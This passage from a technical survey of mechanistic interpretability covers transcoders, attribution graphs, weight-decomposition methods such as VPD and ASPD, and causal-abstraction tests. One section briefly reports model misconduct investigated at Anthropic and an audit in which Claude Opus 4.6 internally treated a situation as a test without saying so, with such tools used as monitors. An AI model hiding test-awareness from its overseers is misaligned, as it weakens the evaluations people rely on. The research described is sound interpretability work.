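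On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, Farnik and colleagues made the connections much sparser with little loss of reconstruction quality. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity is partly learned. This difference is encouraging because the usual interpretability scores often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones in Heap and colleagues' tests.

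In the simplest case, this method doesn't separate colour from shape, even though the argument for separate latents was about connections. If the layer passes on colour and shape independently, a red square takes two connections when the latents on both sides are separate ("red" to "red" and "square" to "square"), but only one when they are combined ("red square" to "red square").

This is because the Jacobian penalty counts the connections in use on each input and then averages over inputs, whereas the graph in the first section counted each connection once, however often the network used it. A later unit for "red" needs two connections from combined latents but only one from separate latents. Only one of those two is in use on any single input, so the duplication doesn't increase the penalty. For words, description length increased when an entry joined the list, and again by much less each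 time the entry was used.

| Method | What it has to reproduce | Preferred latents if the network uses colour and shape independently |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | one layer's activations | combined |
| End-to-end SAE | the network's final output | combined |
| Transcoder | an MLP layer's output, from its input | combined |
| Jacobian SAE | an MLP layer's input and output, with few active connections | combined |

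The last column applies to the two-by-two example, in which one colour and one shape are active at a time. If each factor had nine elements, with three active at a time, sparsity would favour separate latents in all four methods, again whether or not the network used the factors separately.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Networks often spread one step of computation over several layers. If each of five layers strengthens the same feature, five separate transcoders need a chain of five nearly identical latents. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to shorten such chains. A latent in layer l′ detects a pattern there but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l is

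ŷₗ = Σ_{l′ ≤ l} W_{l′→l} z_{l′},

and training minimises, for all layers together,

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wₗᵢ‖ zₗᵢ).

Here Wₗᵢ contains everything that latent i of layer l writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates a count of the active latents.

After training the transcoder, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Each arrow in the graph shows the size of one contribution. The program works backwards from the predicted word and removes everything with little influence. Marks and colleagues also used error nodes in their sparse feature circuits, but they had to estimate most effects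 from gradients through the original layers.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained latents for Texas between those for Dallas and the output "Austin". When the Anthropic researchers replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step exists, but not evidence about every arrow in the graph, because the experiment changed whole groups of latents in the original model and observed only its output.

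The transcoder alone was a much poorer copy. When Anthropic's best versions replaced all the MLP layers, the resulting model gave the same next word as the original about half the time. The error nodes add back what the transcoder misses on each prompt, so an attribution graph always ends in the model's real output, even if latents explain only part of it. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

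Letting each latent write to several later layers makes the graphs easier to read, but it also gives the transcoder more ways to differ from the network. If a network computes something in layer 3, passes it through layer 5 and uses the result in layer 8, a cross-layer latent could write straight from layer 3 to layer 8. The colour and shape example also remains just as hard, because training still penalises one active latent less than two.

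### The right output by another route

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it matches how the network computes its output, not just the output itself. None of the scores above guarantees this. A small example shows that a transcoder can match the output while computing it in a very different way.

Suppose a layer copies three nonnegative inputs to three separate outputs. In nearly all the training data, only one input is active, with a value of at most 1, but the point (1, 1, 1) also occurs many times. A faithful transcoder has three latents, one for each input. Another transcoder has four latents. The first three compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and the equivalents for x₂ and x₃, and each writes to the matching output. The fourth computes √3 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes equally to all three outputs.

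| Input | In the training data | Faithful transcoder | Transcoder with the extra latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | yes | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes, often | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | no | (1, 1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both transcoders fit the training data perfectly. On the repeated point, the faithful one has three active latents and a penalty of 3λ, while the other has one active latent and a penalty of about 1.73λ. Training therefore favours the second, which has memorised the point. Anyone who drew a circuit from it would wrongly conclude that the layer has a detector for this combination.

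Anthropic researchers demonstrated the same failure in a toy model in 2025. Their network computed the absolute value of each of its inputs, and they repeated one data point in the training data. The transcoder devoted a latent to that point instead of computing the absolute values as the network did. They proposed to train transcoders to match the network's Jacobian as well as its output, with an extra term such as

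μ ‖J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x)‖².

In the example above, the layer's Jacobian at (1, 1, 1) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output follows only its own input. The memorising transcoder's Jacobian is all ones, so it differs from the layer's in six entries and its penalty is 6μ. The faithful transcoder becomes the better choice once μ exceeds about 0.21λ. This term encourages derivatives that match the layer's, whereas Jacobian SAEs encourage sparse ones. It still tests only small changes around the training data. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the Jacobian also has about 17 million entries per input, so in practice one would have to sample it.

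It is harder to tell whether this happens in language models, because researchers rarely know the true mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a case where they do. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 that certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and that their effect shifts as the starting year changes.

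Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 Small. It had 79 active latents on average and a token accuracy of 59%, in line with Anthropic's results. Goodfire then drew the graph for 1711, chose the most influential latents, and measured how each one affected every possible answer for about 100 starting years.

Many latents were clearly relevant, but they did not divide the task as the neurons did. One of the most influential promoted years above about 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. A second was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Another promoted small numbers, the wrong direction for this task. More surprisingly, one latent promoted even years after odd ones and was also active before the second half of contrasting pairs such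 as "pros and cons".

The narrow latents look like entries in a lookup table, and sparsity is a reason to expect them. A network could compare years using 99 units, where unit k promotes year k whenever the starting year is lower than k. For a starting year of 11, 88 units would be active. A table with one latent per starting year would give the same answers with only one latent active. A sparse transcoder would therefore favour the table, even though the network makes a comparison.

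Goodfire's results don't prove that this happened. Its researchers selected latents from a single prompt, which explains why so many had a threshold near 11. Hanna and colleagues had combined many prompts, and selecting latents that way might recover a circuit closer to the known one. Goodfire's researchers also measured each latent's effect in isolation, with a technique designed for the original network. For some latents, the texts that activated them most strongly suggested broader behaviour than these measurements did.

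Speech recognition had the same problem, in that a correct output doesn't show how the network produced it. A CTC network can produce a perfect transcript while placing its labels in the wrong frames. But anyone who needed accurate boundaries could check the network's against hand-marked recordings. In language models, people have identified the mechanism for only a few small tasks, such as greater-than, so most of what a model does has no such reference.

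### A change of priorities

Two of the leading groups have since moved away from the goal of complete decomposition. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models into components and tracing their interactions to safety research expected to be useful within about 18 months.

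One reason Lindsey gives for the decision is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The other reasons are more about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less, and Anthropic has had to investigate real cases of misconduct by its models. The decision was therefore not a judgment about any particular loss function, though a method that had delivered complete and reliable circuits would presumably have been hard to set aside.

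Translating activations into text has so far been easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

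These autoencoders are again trained to minimise the error in reconstructing one layer's activations. A description such as "a red square" can be accurate whether later layers use the colour and shape together or separately. This difference may not matter for monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their findings with independent methods.

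In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This is a modest use of circuits to choose among units, and it doesn't require a complete graph.

Others argue that the learned dictionaries were never necessary. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now believes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes them mainly to ordinary flaws in the architecture and to weak tools, and criticises researchers for designing increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the original network. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides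 of each neuron separately, about 90% of these sides had one main job and another 7% had two related ones.

If the neurons are the right units, most of the circularity disappears, because the architecture supplies the units before anyone looks for circuits. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Heap and colleagues' random networks also showed that a clear description is weak evidence that a unit is the right one. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond descriptions by grouping the small circuits that activate each neuron into modes. The number of meanings a neuron has therefore depends on its circuits, even though the neuron itself is fixed in advance. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

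## 2025–2026: decomposing weights into mechanisms

If neurons are not the right units, another way to avoid the circularity is to look for the circuits first. Lucius Bushnaq, who has worked on this approach at Apollo Research and Goodfire, argued for it with an example in which no dictionary is right.

A language model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, and all these directions lie in a space of only 50 dimensions. Fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same space, so each animal is a particular mixture of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for example to work out that a furry animal may bother people with allergies.

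Either set of directions can rebuild the activations by itself. Using both at full strength gives twice the activation, so a dictionary with all 1,050 directions has to halve the strengths. A circuit that reads "elephant" then receives half its input from the "elephant" latent and half from the attributes.

| Dictionary | Connections to a circuit for elephants | Connections to a circuit for size |
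|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

A dictionary can therefore contain all 1,050 directions, but its latents can't have the 1,050 values that the circuits read.

Critics objected that an "elephant" in this model is only a bundle of attributes. The model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, or distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the real units, and using a latent for "elephant" is the same mistake as using one for "red square".

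Bushnaq accepted that the model can't separate an elephant from its attributes, but didn't accept that this determines what the units are. Some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and each would need 50 connections in a graph of attributes. The reasoning Bushnaq rejected would also make neurons the real units, a point the Apollo researchers made in their reply to their critics.

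Another critic imagined training a model further so that it learns a new attribute of animals, such as the Scrabble score of their names. The new circuits might then read a slightly different "elephant" direction from the one the old circuits read. Bushnaq agreed that a tool shouldn't treat the two directions as the same feature, and thought it should show them as related but distinct.

This is a good reply if the aim is to describe circuits, because a feature is then whatever a circuit reads, and two circuits in the same layer can read different directions. It doesn't show that circuits in real networks do this. Bushnaq's main reason for expecting it was that little would force a model's many circuits to share one set of directions.

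The proposed remedy was to split the weights into simple circuits and then find the directions these circuits read and write. This avoids the double counting because the pieces of a weight matrix have to add up to the matrix, not to the activation. If one piece reads "elephant" and another reads "size", each can receive the full value of its own feature.

### From full-size components to rank-one pieces

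Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the k components that contribute most. Training makes this reduced network's output match the original network's. Training also favours simple components, whose matrices read from and write to few directions.

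*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in this method. Each component is a full set of weights, so it takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the method finds the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic method instead builds each weight matrix from rank-one pieces,

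W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

A rank-one piece with input direction v and output direction u adds (v·x)u to the output for an input x. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can also find mechanisms that operate in superposition.

A second network learns to predict how important each piece is on each input. Its prediction g_c lies between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

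m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact. A piece with an importance of 0 may end up anywhere between fully present and fully absent. Training minimises the change in the network's output, the difference between W and the sum of the pieces, and a penalty Σ |g_c|^p on the importances. Without this penalty, the method could simply mark every piece as important.

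The importances play a similar role to the alignment weights in Baum–Welch training. The current pieces affect which ones seem to be in use, and that estimate affects how the pieces change next. Both steps are meant to reduce the same loss, but it is not guaranteed to fall in every round. On small artificial networks, the stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms, including some that the attribution-based method could hardly find.

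### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

The removals can distinguish between divisions that are equally good by an SAE's criteria. In the first section's example of a layer for colours and shapes, suppose the next matrix turns the activations into a single number, 1 for anything red and 0 for anything blue. One piece that reads "red" is enough, but two pieces with the read directions ½(red + square − circle) and ½(red − square + circle) add up to the same matrix. Among red things, the first piece detects squares and the second detects circles.

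| Input | Single "red" piece | "Red square" piece | "Red circle" piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| blue circle | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the method always removed all the unimportant pieces together, it could mark both pieces of the pair as unimportant on blue inputs, where they cancel. Over the four inputs, the single piece would then be important twice and each piece of the pair once, so the totals would tie at two.

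Removing only one piece of the pair on a blue square changes the output from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5. If the pieces have to be removable in any combination, both are important on both blue inputs, and the pair's total rises from two to six. The single piece's total stays at two, so the method now selects it. Other read directions that work for red inputs fail on at least one blue input, because the activations for a red square and a blue circle have the same sum as those for a red circle and a blue square.

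In the other network from the first section, a later unit fires only for red squares, which it could do by adding "red" and "square", subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. A single piece of the weights that reads this sum is important only on red squares, because on every other input the unit stays at zero with or without it. Unlike an SAE, a decomposition of the weights can therefore give the two networks different pieces.

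Testing with random removals can miss pieces that cancel. If the method wrongly marks both pieces as unimportant on a blue square, the output is 0.5(m₁ − m₂), which is typically off by about 0.2. With 100 such pairs feeding the same output, the random errors largely cancel and typically sum to about 2, but the worst choice of removals gives an error of 50.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a worst-case search to training. An optimiser adjusts the removals to change the output as much as possible, and training must still keep the output close to the original. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). When they trained without the search, they found removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

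The requirement also rules out lookup tables. One could invent a piece for each training example that gives the right output on that example, and mark it as important only there. These pieces would pass a test that removes every piece marked unimportant, but they would have nothing to do with how the network works. They fail when pieces for other examples are left on.

For the same reason, explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of pieces explains one input and a second set explains another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

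A rank-one piece can still serve two unrelated mechanisms, so VPD has another penalty, which grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is important. The penalty for a piece that is important 1,000 times is 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970, while two pieces that are important 500 times each have a combined penalty of about 8,970. By itself, this penalty would favour splitting "red" into the pair above, so VPD relies on the removals to prevent that.

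### Small pieces, grouped afterwards

A mechanism may need several directions or several matrices, so a rank-one piece can be smaller than a mechanism. As with over-segmented handwriting, the pieces are deliberately small and a later step groups them. Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the shortest description,

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is how many pieces it has. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the cost of describing each piece.

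Suppose naming a group takes about 10 bits, and two pieces are each important 100 times. If they are always important together, merging them saves 1,000 bits of naming without lengthening the description of the pieces. If they coincide only 50 of those times, the merged group is important 150 times. Naming then takes 1,500 bits instead of 2,000, but describing the pieces takes 300α bits instead of 200α, so merging is worthwhile only if α is below 5.

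The handwriting systems had better evidence for grouping than VPD has, because a recogniser trained on letters could score each group of strokes. VPD groups pieces only by whether they are important at the same position in the text, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions.

VPD also groups the pieces only after training, so the grouping can't affect the pieces themselves. It tests the removal of each piece separately, even when two belong to one mechanism, which is stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods group the pieces during training. They rarely used the groups, because most individual pieces were already interpretable.

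### A four-layer language model

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside its vocabulary embedding table. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important at each position in the text. The 38,912 pieces contain about 121 million numbers, whereas the same number of full-size components would contain about 1.1 trillion.

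| Pieces present | Prediction loss | Share of original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| only the important pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

An SAE with 16 million latents reached 10% on the last measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced every layer at once, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

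Worst-case removals did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still ruin the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, many inactive circuits each add a little noise, which normally cancels. A search that removes only the negative noise can make the rest add up. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that the removals can't be fitted to the noise in each one. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

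For the same number of active units, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting units. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output. When the transcoders were also trained to preserve the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared, although VPD still performed better when training and evaluation conditions differed.

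The evidence on splitting is clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their latents at every size. For this network, at least, VPD avoids the splitting seen in SAEs.

### Attention spread over several heads

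VPD also splits attention layers, which transcoders for MLP layers leave intact. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. The query and key matrices are both sums of pieces, so the score that position t gives to position t′ is a sum over pairs of pieces:

Σ_{c,c′} (v_c · x_t) (u_c · R u_{c′}) (v_{c′} · x_{t′}).

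Here c is a query piece, c′ is a key piece, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Each piece spans all the heads in a layer, so one pair can affect several heads.

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. This model has one too, but a single pair of pieces produces the behaviour in several heads of the same layer. Both pieces are important almost everywhere and contribute most at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces changed little.

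One attention head can do several jobs, which was already a problem for circuits made of whole heads. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a head is also too small a unit, because one behaviour is spread across several heads.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. When they completely removed everything outside the circuit, six pieces were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. They had to keep 150 pieces when they instead searched for the worst combination of removals.

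The six pieces form two readable paths. One runs from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer and carries the information that a princess is female. The other responds to the verb and makes pronouns more likely. Both paths also appear in the larger circuit. Removing the piece at the end of the first path makes "his" the model's top prediction.

Worst-case removals reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005 when only the six pieces were protected, but left it at 0.443 when the 150 were protected. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small circuit is sufficient but far from a complete account, partly because it leaves out whatever suppresses other predictions. Another warning sign is that the small circuit assigned "her" a higher probability than the model itself did.

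The same criticism applies to circuits tested without a worst-case search, such as those of Marks and colleagues. But 150 may be too many, because with only one prompt the search can exploit noise specific to that prompt. Sharing the removals over a batch was meant to prevent this.

For the prompt "The prince lost", the researchers found another six-piece circuit, but its pieces were less specific to gender. When they ran the princess prompt with only these pieces, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

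Editing the weights is a further test of whether the pieces are useful. Several pieces were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one of these pieces to promote the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers deliberately chose an easy case, so the experiment shows that such edits are possible but not that they are generally better.

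### Decomposing one task at a time

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. It adds a catch-all piece to each matrix's decomposition, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the rank-one pieces. The catch-all stays fully switched on for ordinary text, but the worst-case search can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the rank-one pieces have to reproduce the network's output there without it.

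Training on the chosen inputs alone would leave the pieces arbitrary in directions that those inputs never use, so removing the pieces could have unpredictable effects on other text. Including ordinary text in the training prevents this, because the pieces must interfere with that text as little as possible.

They applied this to CSS, the language for laying out web pages, in the same four-layer model. The targeted version needed about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model with only these pieces had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English it often just repeated "the". Removing individual CSS-specific pieces from the original model damaged its predictions for CSS and left its predictions for the other languages almost unchanged.

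Vigouroux and Sharkey studied how a 12-layer model completes two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", with little effect on other text. Training hadn't optimised for such swaps, so this result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction that the pieces match real mechanisms, although short memorised phrases are an easy case.

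The pieces also depend on the chosen inputs. For the same two lines, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. If two pieces are always active together on the chosen inputs, the targeted method may merge them, as the learner of independent words merged "the dog".

Redundancy is a problem for all of these methods. When either of two mechanisms is enough to do a job, the penalty on importances favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network in which either of two attention layers could copy a number, and the decomposition missed much of the copying. They also saw preliminary signs of this in the CSS pieces. ACDC had the same problem with redundant connections.

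### One code for features and weights

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone leave too many possible decompositions open, and that the activations can narrow the choice. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns features and weight pieces together. An encoder turns a residual stream activation r into a sparse code g(r). Each entry of the code is the strength of one feature, and it also switches one weight piece on or off:

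ŷ = Σ_c 1[g_c(r) > 0] (v_c · x) u_c.

Here x is the input of the weight matrix, ŷ is the estimate of its output, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − d(g(r))‖²,

where y = Wx is the true output and d is a decoder that rebuilds r from the code. The first term makes the active pieces reproduce the matrix's effect. The second makes the code a dictionary for the activations. Instead of adding a sparsity penalty, Cao and colleagues limit the average number of active entries, in their main tests to 32.

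A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of ASPD. If λ is zero and the code is computed from the matrix's own input, the direction that switches a piece on can also be the direction the piece reads. ASPD also lets these directions differ, so a piece can respond to one feature and transform another part of the activation.

Learning both with one code doesn't by itself give the right division. In the colour and shape example, a single piece for red squares can pass on both properties. The code switches the other pieces off, so what they would have added doesn't matter. As with transcoders, a limit on the number of active pieces favours one combined piece over two separate ones. VPD rules out the combined pieces because some pieces for other combinations would change the output if they stayed on.

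ASPD gets a training signal from each matrix, so it doesn't have to backpropagate from the final output through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues tested it on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts that activate one piece and one text that activates another, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. In the editing test, they deleted the pieces with the most influence on a chosen latent of a separately trained SAE, and measured how much of the total change fell on that latent. A result of 1 means that deleting random pieces would be just as precise.

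| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix tested | MLP input, first layer | MLP output, middle layer | attention output, middle layer |
| Intruder test: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

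On Gemma-2-2B, VPD's intruder score was at chance. Its pieces also responded to many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Ignoring pieces with importance below 0.1 raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2 Small but only to 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.26 on Qwen-3-8B.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces to study the task with Mary and John. They found pieces in the heads that detect repeated names, and traced their influence to a head that directs attention away from the repeated name. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from that head strongly suppressed this behaviour. Some of the pieces were coarser than the known mechanism; one represented "token after a name", where the circuit needs "token after John".

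### Whether the output must survive ablation

VPD requires that removing any combination of unimportant weight pieces preserve the final output. ASPD drops this requirement, and its active pieces need only reproduce what the matrix does locally.

Cao and colleagues made this choice mainly because of their results. Training the transcoder with random removals reduced its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 Small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. They could not add the worst-case search without substantially changing the method. Training with removals does not always make pieces less readable, however. Dropping them from a version of VPD that also had local reconstruction lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 Small but raised it slightly on the larger models.

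They still consider it valuable in principle, since it would let people edit pieces independently and prevent feature splitting. They doubt whether such independent pieces can be found in large models or would be better in other respects.

The tests are good evidence that VPD, as Cao and colleagues ran it, does not work well on these larger models, but weaker evidence about why. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix per model, so model size, layer depth and matrix type all change together. They also used the same penalty on importances for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe that penalty as one of the most sensitive settings. A version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

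The scores also favour what ASPD optimises. A high intruder score means that a piece responds to a recognisable pattern, but Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that this can come from the activations alone. The editing test is better because it changes the weights, but it measures the result with the latents of an SAE, and ASPD trains its own code to rebuild activations in much the same way. If the network computes with "red" and "square" while the SAE and ASPD's code both contain "red square", an edit can look precise even though ASPD has divided the computation in the wrong place.

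VPD was designed to guarantee that pieces found on different inputs still work when they are present together, and none of these tests measures that. Readable pieces that lack this property may be entries in a lookup table. VPD has so far come closer to providing it, but only in small models and against a fairly short search for the worst case.

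## 2023–2026: whether a joint search has a single right answer

VPD and ASPD both learn units and mechanisms together, but a good score doesn't show that the result is the only one possible. A search can stop at a local optimum and give a wrong answer, as Baum–Welch training can. A better search would fix that, but it wouldn't help if several incompatible explanations had perfect scores. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence admits only one, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the units.

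### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. According to the theory of causal abstraction, the network does if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The MIB benchmark's test with the carried 1 applies this criterion. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions in a layer match the variables.

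*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the input is four objects and the answer is "true" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. One possible algorithm sets L to +1 if the left pair matches and −1 if not, sets R the same way for the right pair, and answers "true" if L = R. Suppose a network stores L + R in one neuron and L − R in another, and answers "true" if the first neuron's value is further from zero than the second's.

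| | L | R | Neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A A B C | +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | false |
| Source input: D E F F | −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | false |
| Base input with L from the source | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | true |

The test runs the network on the base input but gives L its value from the source. The answer should change to "true", even though each input alone gives "false". Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second gives (0, −2), which is still "false". The swap works along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. For base activations b and source activations s, it produces

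b + (v·s − v·b) v.

Here v·b is 1.41 and v·s is −1.41, so the swap subtracts 2 from each neuron and gives (−2, 0).

DAS searches for v by rotating the layer's axes and swapping values along some of the rotated axes between many pairs of inputs. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps on new pairs that give the answer the algorithm predicts. The units DAS finds therefore depend on the mechanism, which a researcher has to propose first.

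### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The table shows the results of swapping values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

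| Direction of the swap | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies on ordinary inputs. In the mixture, the difference in the first unit changes the second, so the output is right even though neither unit normally carries x to the output.

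Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in a layer of neurons that plays little part in the task and once in the residual stream. Then they removed the part of each direction that is disconnected from the later computation.

| What the swap replaces | Preference for the right name removed | Answers reversed |
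|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neuron layer | 47% | 4% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

In the neuron layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL, where changing activations along directions in a neuron layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

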